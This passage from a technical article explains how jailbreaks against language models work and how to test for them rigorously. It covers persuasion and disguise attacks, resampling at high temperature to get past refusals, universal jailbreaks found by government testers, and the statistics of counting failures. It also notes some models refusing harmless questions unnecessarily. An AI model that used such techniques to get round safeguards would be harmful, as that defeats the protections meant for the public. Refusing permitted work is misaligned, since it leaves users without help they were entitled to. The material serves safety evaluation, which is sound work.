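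The finding matters because persuasion takes no technical skill, and because GPT-5 mini is newer than most of the models in this field's laboratory studies. Persuasion can work on a model that has no feelings, because pre-training text is full of people who give way to authority or return a favour, and a model that learns to continue such text may well reproduce the pattern.

Further training can make persuasive rewording less effective. In experiments by Chua and colleagues, such rewording succeeded on 66 percent of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 73 percent to Qwen-2.5-7B. Supervised refusal training cut these rates to 4 and 28 percent, and HARC cut them to 1 and 4 percent. Persuasion therefore seems easier to train against than code disguises, probably because the request stays in ordinary language, where the model's harm signal works best.

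### How attackers find these inputs

Different attacks can expose the same weakness, but they require different levels of access to the model. Park and colleagues distinguish black-box attacks, which use only the model's replies; grey-box attacks, which also use token probabilities; and white-box attacks, which use the model's internals.

| How the input is found | What happens | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
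| By hand | A person writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises | An ordinary chat window |
| By automated search | A program alters the text and keeps changes that improve a score | Token probabilities, or the model's weights if the search uses gradients |
| By another model | A second language model proposes rewordings and learns from the replies | The ability to send many prompts and read the replies |
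| Over several turns | A person or a model works towards the request in the course of a conversation | A chat that keeps its history |

These routes overlap, since a second model can also conduct a long conversation. Chua and colleagues note that multi-turn attacks have bypassed even strong defences that reshape a model's activations.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

Many newer models write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they give a final answer. This should help with some of the weaknesses above, because the model no longer has to decide within its first few words whether to refuse, and it can compare an unfamiliar request with its rules. Results so far are mixed and depend mainly on how clear the rule is.

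The most encouraging evidence comes from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which varied how long OpenAI's 2024 models o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering. On many tasks with an unambiguous right answer, such as a sum containing a message planted to change the result, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Nobody had trained the models against these attacks. This is unusual because defences normally have to be designed with the attack in mind.

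Results were worse on requests for harmful information. An automated attacker often found a wording that could be answered without a clear violation, and more reasoning did not prevent this. Zaremba and colleagues point out that even human graders disagree about such cases. They compare the model to a judge, who can use more time to apply a clear law better but not to fix a vague one.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same split in 12 open reasoning models. The researchers forced each model to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions in about 35 percent of cases at the shortest setting and 75 percent at the longest. Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent of plainly harmful requests however long it reasoned.

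Visible reasoning made matters worse. If each token has at least a small probability p of containing something harmful, the chance that harmful material appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

With p at one in ten thousand, this is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning instead of the final answer, safety on harmful requests dropped by 20 to 40 percent as the reasoning grew longer. The practical danger depends on whether the product shows users the reasoning. If it doesn't, they can't simply copy from it, though attackers may sometimes extract it by other means.

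Extra reasoning also seems to help most where a model is already strong. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that reasoning adds more resistance when the parts of an attack resemble the training data, and it reports larger gains for models that were already more robust. If this hypothesis is right, reasoning can complement broad safety training but cannot replace it. The gap in coverage that Wei and colleagues described in 2023 would persist, because a model that has learned nothing useful about a disguise has little to reason from.

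The dependence on opening words may not disappear either. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models and found that the text of the reasoning strongly influenced whether the model refused. In distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model's output, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could completely determine whether the model refused, so the vulnerable point had moved from the start of the answer to the start of the reasoning. However, removing refusal directions from the reasoning models worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and did more damage to general abilities. Reblitz-Richardson found that the reasoning of GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, could lead it either to refuse or to drop a refusal.

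Results are similarly mixed for longer conversations. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine leading reasoning models by pressuring them over several turns to abandon their answers. Most resisted significantly better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. The study measured whether a model sticks to an answer, which is related to refusing a harmful request but not the same.

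Attackers have also begun to target models' reasoning, with inputs that make a harmful goal look like a legitimate step in a larger task. In tests for *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026), these attacks often had success rates close to 100 percent against unprotected reasoning models, and two families of attacks succeeded every time. Adding a system that checks the reasoning for consistency and falls back on a safer reply cut the rate to 15 percent or lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, both from 2025.

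## Setting up a test

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, describes every test by five parts: the target model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge. The tester chooses these before sending the first prompt, and changing any of them changes what the result means. Papers often differ on several at once, so they can report very different success rates for what they call the same attack. *JailbreakBench*, a shared set of tests from 2024, was an earlier attempt to make success rates and costs comparable.

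### What the model must not do

The tester first has to define a failure. It could be any reply that breaches the model owner's policy or, under a stricter definition, only a reply that gives real help towards harm.

A breach of policy is easier to test for than real help to an attacker, because the rules are written down and a judge can apply them without expert knowledge. This definition suits a company that wants to compare releases of its product. But under it, replies that help nobody also count as successful attacks, as when a model agrees to explain a weapon and gets the chemistry wrong. Real help is the better standard for catastrophic harms, although it requires expert judges, who must also consider what the attacker could have found with a search engine. That standard fits some other harms badly, since abuse or encouragement of self-harm can do damage without being useful to anyone.

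The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses a standard between the two. In the tests for its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an attack counted as strong only if the forbidden information it extracted was roughly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. This excludes attacks that make the model comply but badly degrade its answers. UK AISI still warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because a novice may be unable to use the answer.

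Whichever definition the tester chooses, it helps to write down, before seeing any replies, what a failing reply to each request would contain. Otherwise the standard tends to drift towards whatever the model produces.

### Which requests to send

Many testers use ready-made collections, and two of the most popular are AdvBench, with 520 requests, and HarmBench, whose standard set has 200. People with harmful intent rarely state it openly, but *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, February 2026) found that both collections overuse obviously alarming phrases, such as "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught".

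The collections also contain near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter used software to score how similar requests are in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45 percent of AdvBench requests had a near-duplicate. At 0.85, only about 11 percent were unique, compared with nearly 94 percent in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Merging near-copies at 0.9 reduced AdvBench from 520 requests to 207, while HarmBench stayed at 200. If near-copies get the same answer, a tester who treats all 520 AdvBench requests as independent will report a margin of error more than a third too small.

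The alarm phrases have a larger effect. Golchin and Wetter had a language model rewrite the requests without the phrases, keeping the harmful aim and the details, and sent both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The average success rate rose from 4 to 88 percent on AdvBench and from 11 to 79 percent on HarmBench. It rose just as sharply on a third collection that was not used to design the rewriting.

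The rewriting altered more than the phrases, and GPT-5.1 both wrote the new versions and judged the replies, so the phrases alone may explain only part of the gap. The gap is still too large to ignore. A low attack success rate on these collections shows that a model refuses blunt requests, which is useful to know if most people who misuse it are careless, but it gives little evidence of whether the model would refuse carefully worded ones.

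A better test set includes both blunt requests and requests written in ordinary language by people who know the subject, with results reported separately for each group. The set should also stay private, since developers may train on anything public.

The difficulty of the requests also affects what a test can measure. Hong and colleagues took 100 requests from three public collections, choosing half because models often answered them without any attack and half because models seldom did. Testers can use the first half to measure how much a defence helps and the second to measure how much an attack helps. Because the requests were chosen this way, the average failure rate across them doesn't estimate how often a model fails on harmful requests in general.

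### Who the attacker is

A threat model is a written statement of what the attacker can do. For evasion-style attacks, it should cover the attacker's access, knowledge and time, and the attempt budget K, which is the number of replies the attacker may sample for one request.

The first step is to specify the attacker's access, because it determines which kinds of attack are possible. Hong and colleagues treat black-box, grey-box and white-box access as different threats rather than degrees of one threat. This seems right, because someone with the weights can retrain the model and may not try a clever prompt at all.

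Knowledge means how much the attacker knows about the defence. It is safest to assume the attacker knows all of it, because employees may leak details and outsiders can learn a good deal by probing. How much time and how many attempts the attacker gets depend on the product. A service can limit the number of attempts, K, by suspending accounts after a few flagged messages, but this is not possible with a downloaded model.

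The threat model should also include the attacker's tools. In one attack on the open model Qwen3-8B, Hong and colleagues varied only the helper, a second language model that helps write the prompt, and the success rate ranged from 27 to 61 percent. The most effective helper was Vicuna-13B, an old model with little training in refusal. The far more capable GPT-5.2 reached 42 percent, partly because it refused to help in 14 of 100 cases. A test team that uses only safety-trained commercial models as helpers may therefore underestimate an attacker who uses models that refuse less often.

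Most products face more than one kind of attacker. A tester can write one profile for a casual user who tries ten prompts from the internet and another for an expert who knows the defence and has weeks to attack it, then report a result for each. The tester should specify the system under test just as precisely. Park and colleagues found that even a system prompt that doesn't mention safety can greatly change attack success rates, so the test should use the system prompt that customers will get. Companies update hosted models, so the tester should also record the exact model version and the test date.

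### The request without an attack

Every test should include the unmodified request as a baseline. If a model answers 40 percent of harmful requests when a user asks plainly and 42 percent when the user disguises them, the main problem is that the safety training often fails even without a disguise.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds shared benchmarks, used this pairing in version 0.5 of its Jailbreak Benchmark. The benchmark scores a system before and after the attack and treats the difference as the main result, though it reports all three numbers. The difference can mislead when it stands alone. Let h be the share of requests that an attack turns from a safe reply to a harmful one, and s the share that it turns from harmful to safe. Then

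ASR under attack = ASR at baseline + h − s.

Hong and colleagues measured each term with 16 attacks that need no access to a model's internals:

| Models | Baseline | Newly harmful (h) | Newly safe (s) | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hosted models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.3% | 20.4% | 4.2% | 26.5% |
| Five small open models | 36.0% | 21.2% | 20.3% | 36.8% |

On the open models the difference is less than one percentage point, even though the attacks produced new harmful replies about as often as on the hosted models. The small models often could not follow the rewritten request, which offset the gain. One of them, Ministral-8B, gave harmful replies to 55 percent of plain requests but only 25 percent of attacked ones. A more capable successor might understand the same prompts.

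An easy check is to disguise harmless questions in the same way as the harmful ones. If the model cannot answer the harmless questions, a low attack success rate on the harmful ones is not evidence of safety.

Harmless requests are just as necessary for testing a defence. The strongest filter that Hong and colleagues tried on the hosted models cut attack success from 26.5 to 2.7 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 61 percentage points, which is too large a loss for a commercial product.

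### Which attacks to use, and which to keep back

Informal collections of attacks tend to consist mostly of well-known ones, such as role-play templates. If the mix of attacks changes between two tests, a model can appear to improve when it has not. MLCommons (2026) released version 0.7 of the Jailbreak Benchmark in February to address this problem.

The method appears in full in Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. Its threat model is narrow: an outsider sends one English message through the ordinary interface and knows nothing of the system prompt or the weights. Long conversations, other languages, poisoned training data and instructions planted in documents are all out of scope. Within these limits, Maple and colleagues sort attacks by how the prompt works on the model and keep the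 type of harm as a separate label. They use four families:

- Perturbation changes spelling or wording and keeps the meaning.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in a code or an unusual format.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or take on a persona.
- Composition and ordering arranges harmful and harmless pieces within one message.

Each prompt must belong to exactly one of the finer categories below these, so that two organisations label it the same way and can compare results. This rule excludes prompts that mix techniques with no dominant one, although real attackers often mix techniques. Hong and colleagues instead gave each attack as many labels as apply, which describes attacks more faithfully but produces less clean statistics.

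Version 0.7 contains no scores because Maple and colleagues had not yet measured how reliable their judges were on each family, and they thought publishing a ranking before then would mislead people. MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026. Holding back the scores was a sound decision, but it means that version 0.7 is a guide to building a test and can't help a buyer choose a model.

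A list of families also helps a tester decide what to withhold. The people who build a defence should not see every family in the test, because the defence can become fitted to the attacks used to develop it. Splitting prompts at random is too weak, since near-copies end up on both sides. Withholding a whole family better measures how the defence handles a new kind of attack. This matters because Chua and colleagues found that refusal training made persuasive rewordings less successful but disguises as code more successful. Once the defence team has studied the results, the tester needs to withhold a different family.

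### Why the attacker must adapt

Even unseen attack families come from people who weren't thinking about this particular defence, whereas a real attacker will study it. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues describe how this has mattered repeatedly for image classifiers. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs. An attack published in 2018 defeated seven defences that worked by hiding the gradient. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke another 13 and argued that anyone who proposes a defence should design new attacks against it, because well-known attacks are too weak a test.

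The original tests of defences with hidden gradients measured only whether one search method worked, but the result was reported as robustness. The standard attacks relied on the gradient, so their success rate dropped once a defence had made it useless. The bad inputs still existed, and an attacker could find them by replacing the missing gradient with an approximation.

The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Hong and colleagues let each attack query the defended system, so attacks that revise their prompts could adapt to the defence, which is the least a tester should allow. But their attacks were general ones from the literature, and the strong filter in their results relied partly on a fixed list of forbidden phrases. An attacker who knew the list would probably do better, so the 2.7 percent is best read as a minimum.

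A proper adaptive test gives the attackers a description of the defence, access to the complete system and a budget fixed in advance. When OpenAI worked with UK AISI on its safeguards against biological misuse, it gave AISI's testers unreleased prototypes and its internal policy guidance. It also let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections so that the testers could probe others separately. Few outside testers get this much access, and even with it, a failed attack shows only that these testers did not break the defence within their budget.

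### Expert time as a measure

A success rate does not describe adaptive attackers well, because they keep changing the attack until it works. UK AISI therefore records how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many forbidden requests. It has found one in every system it has tested.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Finding an attack took 10 minutes of expert time for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. Success rates would hardly have distinguished the models, since both attacks worked about equally well once found. Progress was also uneven across topics. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, Davies (2025) gave figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes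 for other harmful content.

The Decoder reported that in 2026 UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. For the later GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further work to reveal similar ones.

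Expert time is easy to understand and is what defenders are trying to increase, but it is a rough measure. One team's search is a single trial, and a different expert might have had the idea in the first hour. The 10-minute result came from applying a publicly known weakness, so the same model would have taken longer to break before that weakness became public. Privileged access also shortens the search. The time applies only to the first attacker, since others can copy a jailbreak in seconds even if it took seven hours to find. If the experts run out of time, the tester should record that limit, for example as "more than 40 hours", rather than "secure".

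Money is another possible unit. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The GPT-5.6 Sol result does not necessarily contradict UK AISI's earlier success in breaking GPT-5.6 in every round. OpenAI had patched the reported attacks before FAR.AI's test, and the two teams probably differed in access and effort.

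### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to test one chatbot with 200 requests. It sends each request plainly and in five disguises, one from each of five attack families, and draws 50 replies every time. The total is

200 × (1 + 5) × 50 = 60,000 replies.

Testing with the guard classifier on and off doubles the total to 60,000 replies. Generating them may be affordable, but judging them at one minute each would take a person 1,000 hours. Each cut below starts from the full plan.

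| Cut | Replies left | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 40 near-copies from the requests | 48,000 | Whether small changes in wording matter |
| Draw 10 replies instead of 50 | 12,000 | Rare failures |
| Keep 40 requests instead of 200 | 12,000 | Failures on the topics left out |
| Drop two attack families | 40,000 | The worst weakness, if it lies in one of them |
| Drop the baseline | 50,000 | Whether the attacks made any difference |

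Near-copies should go first, because they add so little. After that, the company should usually cut replies before requests. If n is the number of requests and m the number of replies to each, the variance of the average success rate in one condition is about

B/n + W/(n · m),

where B measures how much requests differ from one another and W how much replies to the same request differ. Extra replies shrink only the second term. Say the chance of success averages 20 percent and varies between requests with a standard deviation of 30 points, which makes B 0.09 and W 0.07. The full plan then has a standard error of 2.1 points. Cutting to 10 replies raises it to 2.2, while cutting to 40 requests raises it to 4.8, for the same saving.

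Cutting the number of replies makes rare failures easier to miss. A prompt that fails once in 50 replies has an 82 percent chance of showing no failure in ten. The company can catch some of these failures by working in two stages. It draws ten replies for each of the 1,200 combinations of request and condition, then 40 more for 200 of them, for a total of 20,000 replies. Some of those 200 should be picked at random from the combinations with no failures so far, or the rare failures will stay hidden. If the question is whether a patient attacker can get one dangerous answer, the company should instead keep all 50 replies for a short list of the most serious requests.

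Hong and colleagues tested 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence on 100 requests each, but collected only one reply per request, at temperature zero. The resulting 166,200 replies allow an unusually broad comparison but don't show how replies vary at ordinary settings.

Attack families should be among the last things cut from a test. GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies in 4.7 percent of cases on average across 16 attacks in that study, but in 41.8 percent under the worst one. Without that attack, the average would have been 2.2 percent and the results would not have shown the model's main weakness. Any summary should therefore report the worst family alongside the average. Cisco (2026), which sells security products for AI, advises companies to publish success rates by family of strategy with every release.

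Cisco also argues that single-message tests understate the risk from attackers who keep trying, and all five families in this example use single messages. Cutting to 10 replies frees 800 hours of judging. The company could use a few days of that time to have an expert hold long conversations with the chatbot and note the time of the first bypass.

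## How random replies change the count of failures

A language model draws each reply at random, so every request has some probability p of getting a harmful reply, which testers can only estimate. If p is 1 in 50, almost everyone who tries the request once will see a safe reply. An attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful reply depends on both p and K, the number of attempts allowed. Many success rates seem to contradict each other because researchers counted harmful replies in different ways, even though the values of p were similar.

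### What one refusal tells a tester

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to never answer a certain request or to answer it one time in 100. A model that never answers would always refuse, but a model that answers one time in 100 would also refuse 99 percent of the time. A single refusal therefore lowers the probability that the model sometimes answers only from 50 percent to 49.7 percent. After 90 refusals in a row, the probability is still 29 percent, and it falls below 5 percent only after about 300.

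The attacker's chances follow from the same arithmetic. One try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the probability that all K fail is that number multiplied by itself K times, so

P(at least one harmful reply in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent in 10 tries, 60 percent in 90 tries and 95 percent in 299 tries, even though the attack itself has not improved.

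The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one try does not affect the next. This is reasonable when somebody sends the same text in a new conversation each time. It fails in one long conversation, because the model's earlier refusals become part of its input, and when an attacker rewrites the prompt after each reply. Each value of p applies only to a request in a particular setting, since Park and colleagues found that even an ordinary system prompt can change it greatly.

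### One harmful reply, or a harmful reply every time

Testers who draw several replies per request have to decide how to combine them. For a request with p at 50 percent and ten replies, this choice greatly affects the count of failures.

| What counts as success | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of K replies is harmful | 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ | 99.9% | Can a patient attacker get one harmful reply? |
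| A single reply is harmful | p | 50% | What share of replies to this request will be harmful? |
| All K replies are harmful | pᴷ | 0.1% | Does the prompt work every time? |

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue for the "all of K" rule. They had noticed that a prompt from a method with a published success rate of 80 percent might work in only five attempts out of ten. Their rule suits anyone who needs a prompt to be dependable, such as a tester who wants a developer to be able to reproduce a bug, or a criminal who builds the prompt into an automated product. It is a poor measure of safety, though. Raising K pushes the score of any imperfect attack towards zero, while a person who wants one dangerous answer needs only one success. (In their own experiments, scores fell with repetition because the judge changed its verdicts, which is a separate problem.)

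A study can mislead when it applies different rules to the attacks it compares. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2023 comparison in which one attack scored 89 percent and another 31 percent. The higher-scoring attack could choose among 392 replies per request, while the other got only one. Even if each reply has only a 1 percent chance of success, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98 percent of the time, so the two scores can't establish which attack is better.

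Repeating a plain request can succeed as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and got at least one success on 83 percent of them. In an earlier study, most jailbreaks tested on the same model with about as many tries scored below 60 percent. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different judges and some of the "harmful" requests were fairly innocent, such as one for tips on adult dating apps. Even so, testers should collect as many replies without the attack as with it, or they may credit the attack prompt with successes that came from repetition.

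### Why an average misleads

Requests differ in p, and an average hides the difference. If every request in a set has a p of 1 percent, 90 tries at each will break about 60 percent of them. If instead half the requests never fail and the other half fail 2 percent of the time, the average p is still 1 percent, but 90 tries at each will break only about 42 percent of the set (84 percent of the half that can fail). No number of tries will break more than 50 percent.

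When requests differ in how often they fail, putting their average failure rate into the "any of K" formula always overestimates the share of broken requests. Raising the failure rate of a request that already breaks easily adds little to its chance of being counted as broken, so failures concentrated in a few requests break fewer requests than the same number spread evenly. With "all of K", using the average gives an underestimate. For example, if half the requests always fail and half never do, the average failure rate is 50 percent and the correct result under both rules is 50 percent. Using that average as p for every request, with K = 10, would give 99.9 percent for "any of K" and 0.1 percent for "all of K".

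A tester should therefore keep a separate count for each request, work out the chance of a break for each one and average only at the end. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, mention a formula from research on code generation that does this without first estimating p. If c of the m replies to a request are harmful, the chance that K replies picked from those m include at least one harmful reply is

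1 − C(m − c, K) / C(m, K),

where C(m, K) is the number of ways to choose K things out of m. One harmful reply in 50 gives a 20 percent chance for a budget of ten. The formula works only up to K = m. Beyond that, the tester has to forecast.

### When a test finds no failures

A clean test still leaves room for failures. Suppose n independent replies contain no harmful one. The largest p that would produce such a clean result at least 5 percent of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this gives

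p ≈ 3/n

as the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. After 100 clean replies, p could still be as high as about 3 percent, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3 percent.

A model that gives 1,000 clean replies in testing could still give about 3,000 harmful answers per million such requests. The tester would need three million clean replies to lower the limit to one expected harmful answer per million.

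This calculation assumes that every test reply answers a different request, picked at random from the kind of traffic the service will get. Testers usually draw many replies to each of a few requests instead. If a tester draws 50 replies to each of 200 requests and all are harmless, treating the 10,000 replies as independent gives a limit of 0.03 percent, or 300 harmful answers in a million. But perhaps 1.5 percent of all requests fail every time. A random sample of 200 requests would miss all of these about 5 percent of the time. The limit is therefore 3/200, or 15,000 harmful answers in a million, unless the tester has some other reason to think that no request fails so reliably. Drawing more replies to the same requests would not lower this limit, because the requests that fail may be outside the sample.

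The same mistake makes margins of error too small when a test does find failures. In the earlier example of a company with 200 requests and an average success rate of 20 percent, treating the 10,000 replies as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 points and an interval from about 19 to 21 percent. The correct standard error is 2.1 points, which gives an interval from about 16 to 24 percent. The tester can find it by computing one success rate per request and calculating the margin of error from the spread of those 200 rates. Repeatedly resampling whole requests, each with all its replies, is an equivalent method.

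Published work is inconsistent about what to count as one observation. Monteuuis and colleagues count each pairing of a prompt with a random seed (the number that starts the random draws) separately, so 1,000 prompts with five seeds become 5,000 observations. If the five runs of each prompt always agreed, the correct interval would be more than twice as wide. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, drew 20 replies to each of 876 harmful requests and calculated the intervals over the requests, not the individual replies, which is the better choice.

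### Fifty requests, a hundred replies each

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested the effect of repeating requests without any attack in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026). They took 50 requests from a subset of AdvBench without near-duplicates and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer.

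When the model replied once to each request, none of the 50 replies counted as a success. When it replied 100 times to each request, every request had at least one reply without any of the listed refusal phrases, so the success rate by keyword matching was 100 percent. The success rate was 50 percent when a language model scored the replies against a written rubric that included how specific and convincing they were.

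The single-reply result and the repeated one are compatible. By the rule above, no failures in 50 replies is consistent with an average p of up to about 6 percent. For half the requests to fail at least once in 100 tries, the average p must be at least about 0.7 percent, however p varies across requests. If the rubric judge was right, and leaving sampling error aside, the average lies between these limits. The experiment produced 5,000 replies but covered only 50 requests, so the 50 percent figure has an interval from about 37 to 63 percent.

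#### Suppressed behaviour or noise?

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made harmful answers unlikely without removing them, so they appear when the model is sampled enough times. They call this "probabilistic suppression". They also accept that some of the successes may be noise, because random sampling produces more odd and incoherent text, and the judge may wrongly count some of it as harmful.

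Noise explains much of the 100 percent figure. Some of the replies that avoided refusal phrases were incoherent and merely contained words from the request. Noise could in principle explain the 50 percent figure too, because picking the worst of many replies also selects for the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one in 145 harmless replies, it will report a success on about half of all requests after 100 replies to each, even if the model never fails.

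The better evidence for suppression comes from an informal manual check, in which a reader found a real success on about 42 percent of the requests and largely agreed with the rubric judge about which ones they were. The reader had no fixed criteria, so the figure is rough, but an artefact of the judge should not have held up so well when a person read the replies. Suppression also fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that this model's refusals depended heavily on the first few words of its reply, which random sampling will occasionally change. A further test would be to run the experiment again with new random draws. Suppressed behaviour should recur on the same requests, whereas noise should affect most requests to a similar degree.

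Llama 2 dates from 2023, and few would choose it for a new product. The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven open models, including Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and three sizes of Gemma 4. For each model, it sampled ten replies at temperature 2 to every prompt the model had refused at temperature 0. Between 14.5 and 38.2 percent of these prompts got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

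A reply that is not a refusal may still be harmless, and some of the prompts were harmless questions that the models had refused unnecessarily. The temperature was also far above the usual range. So the study shows that repeated sampling can get past refusals in recent models, but not how often it produces a usable harmful answer at ordinary settings.

The data show that refusals fail more easily on some prompts than on others. On average, a single reply at temperature 2 kept the refusal 91.9 percent of the time. If every refused prompt had the same 8.1 percent chance of losing its refusal, ten draws would have broken 57 percent of them. The share broken was well below this for all seven models. Part of the gap arises because the 8.1 percent includes garbled text, which did not count as a coherent non-refusal, but much of it probably arises because p varies widely between prompts.

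### What temperature does

Temperature changes the odds of each token, so it should change p, the chance that a single reply fails. Studies differ, however, on whether a higher temperature raises or lowers p. Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the average failure rate across replies from the "any of K" count, which counts a prompt as a failure if at least one of its K replies fails.

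Suppose a model only chooses between a refusing and a compliant opening. For request A, the refusing opening scores 4 points higher. For request B, the compliant opening scores 4 points higher. The temperature formula then gives these chances of compliance:

| Temperature | A: one reply | A: any of 10 replies | B: one reply | Average of A and B, one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 99.97% | 50% |
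| 1 | 1.8% | 17% | 98.2% | 50% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 72% | 88.1% | 50% |

A higher temperature weakens whichever tendency is stronger, so the model becomes less likely to refuse A and less likely to answer B. The two effects cancel exactly in this example, but in a real test the average failure rate may go up or down, depending on the mix of requests. An attacker who can try each request ten times still benefits, because the model becomes much more likely to answer requests like A at least once, and requests like B remain easy to get answered.

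Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies from Llama 2 to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 sampling settings. The average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. As temperature rose, the chance that a single reply would succeed fell for many requests, but for others it rose from practically zero to slightly above zero. Over 49 tries, that small increase makes at least one success much more likely.

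Between temperature 0 and temperature 1, the two counts moved in opposite directions in Larsen's tests of four open models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model gave five replies per request at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The share of requests whose label changed between the five replies rose from 5–12 percent at temperature 0 to 12–24 percent at temperature 1, while full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3 percent. Larsen suggests that some replies there were too incoherent to answer the request. The cancellation in the table may be another reason, since a model that usually answers will refuse more often when the temperature rises.

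Other studies measure average success and find that temperature has small or mixed effects. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports increases for most models between temperature 0 and 1, but the success rate for Qwen2.5-32B, its example of a "temperature-fragile" model, rose only from 87.4 to 90.1 percent. Monteuuis and colleagues varied the target model's temperature over the same range and saw success rates move by at most 18 points, with no consistent direction. Park and colleagues found that their system prompts shifted success rates at every temperature they tried, though the pattern differed between attacks.

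Above temperature 1 the evidence is more consistent. In tests by Howard and colleagues, Llama 3.1 kept between 98.5 and 99.7 percent of its refusals at temperature 1, depending on the prompt set, but only about 92 percent at temperature 2. Replies from Qwen2.5 showed how refusals are lost. On prompts that the model refused at temperature 0, 43 percent of replies at temperature 2 departed from the usual opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal.

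This suggests a repair, which Howard and colleagues built. The software first writes the opening of a reply at temperature 0. If the opening looks like a refusal, the software finishes that reply and sends it. Otherwise it discards the opening and samples at the chosen temperature as usual. With this check, the share of refused prompts that the model complied with at least once in ten tries fell from 14.5–38.2 percent to 1.5–11.9 percent, and the typical reply to a request that the model did not refuse took only 2 to 4 percent longer. The check does not stop a jailbreak that works at temperature 0, and it also preserves unnecessary refusals.

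Testers should use the temperature that customers will get. If customers can set it themselves, the test should include the top of the permitted range. A difference of a few points in the average between temperatures 0 and 1 matters little compared with the number of requests that move from never failing to sometimes failing.

Larsen also shows that instability varies widely by type of request. In Llama 3.1, 89 percent of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 replies got the same label, while none of the requests about self-harm were. Counting partial compliance as refusal cut the share of requests whose label varied between replies from 24.9 to 11.4 percent, averaged over the four models. So much of the instability involves hedged answers and requests whose harm is debatable.

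Larsen advises drawing at least three replies per request, which was enough to match the model's majority label about 95 percent of the time. But an attacker looks for the occasional compliant reply, and three refusals leave p almost unknown. The paper also reports that the median request took two expected tries to break, but this figure covers only requests that had already produced a compliant reply in 20 draws, so it leaves out most of the hard ones.

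### Why temperature 0 still varies

The same prompt often gets different replies even at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most probable token. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models, ten times each, at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5's replies matched exactly in 98.5 percent of comparisons, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's matched in only 58.5 percent. Larsen got five identical replies from Llama 3.1 for 73.4 percent of prompts and from Qwen 2.5 for 17.6 percent.

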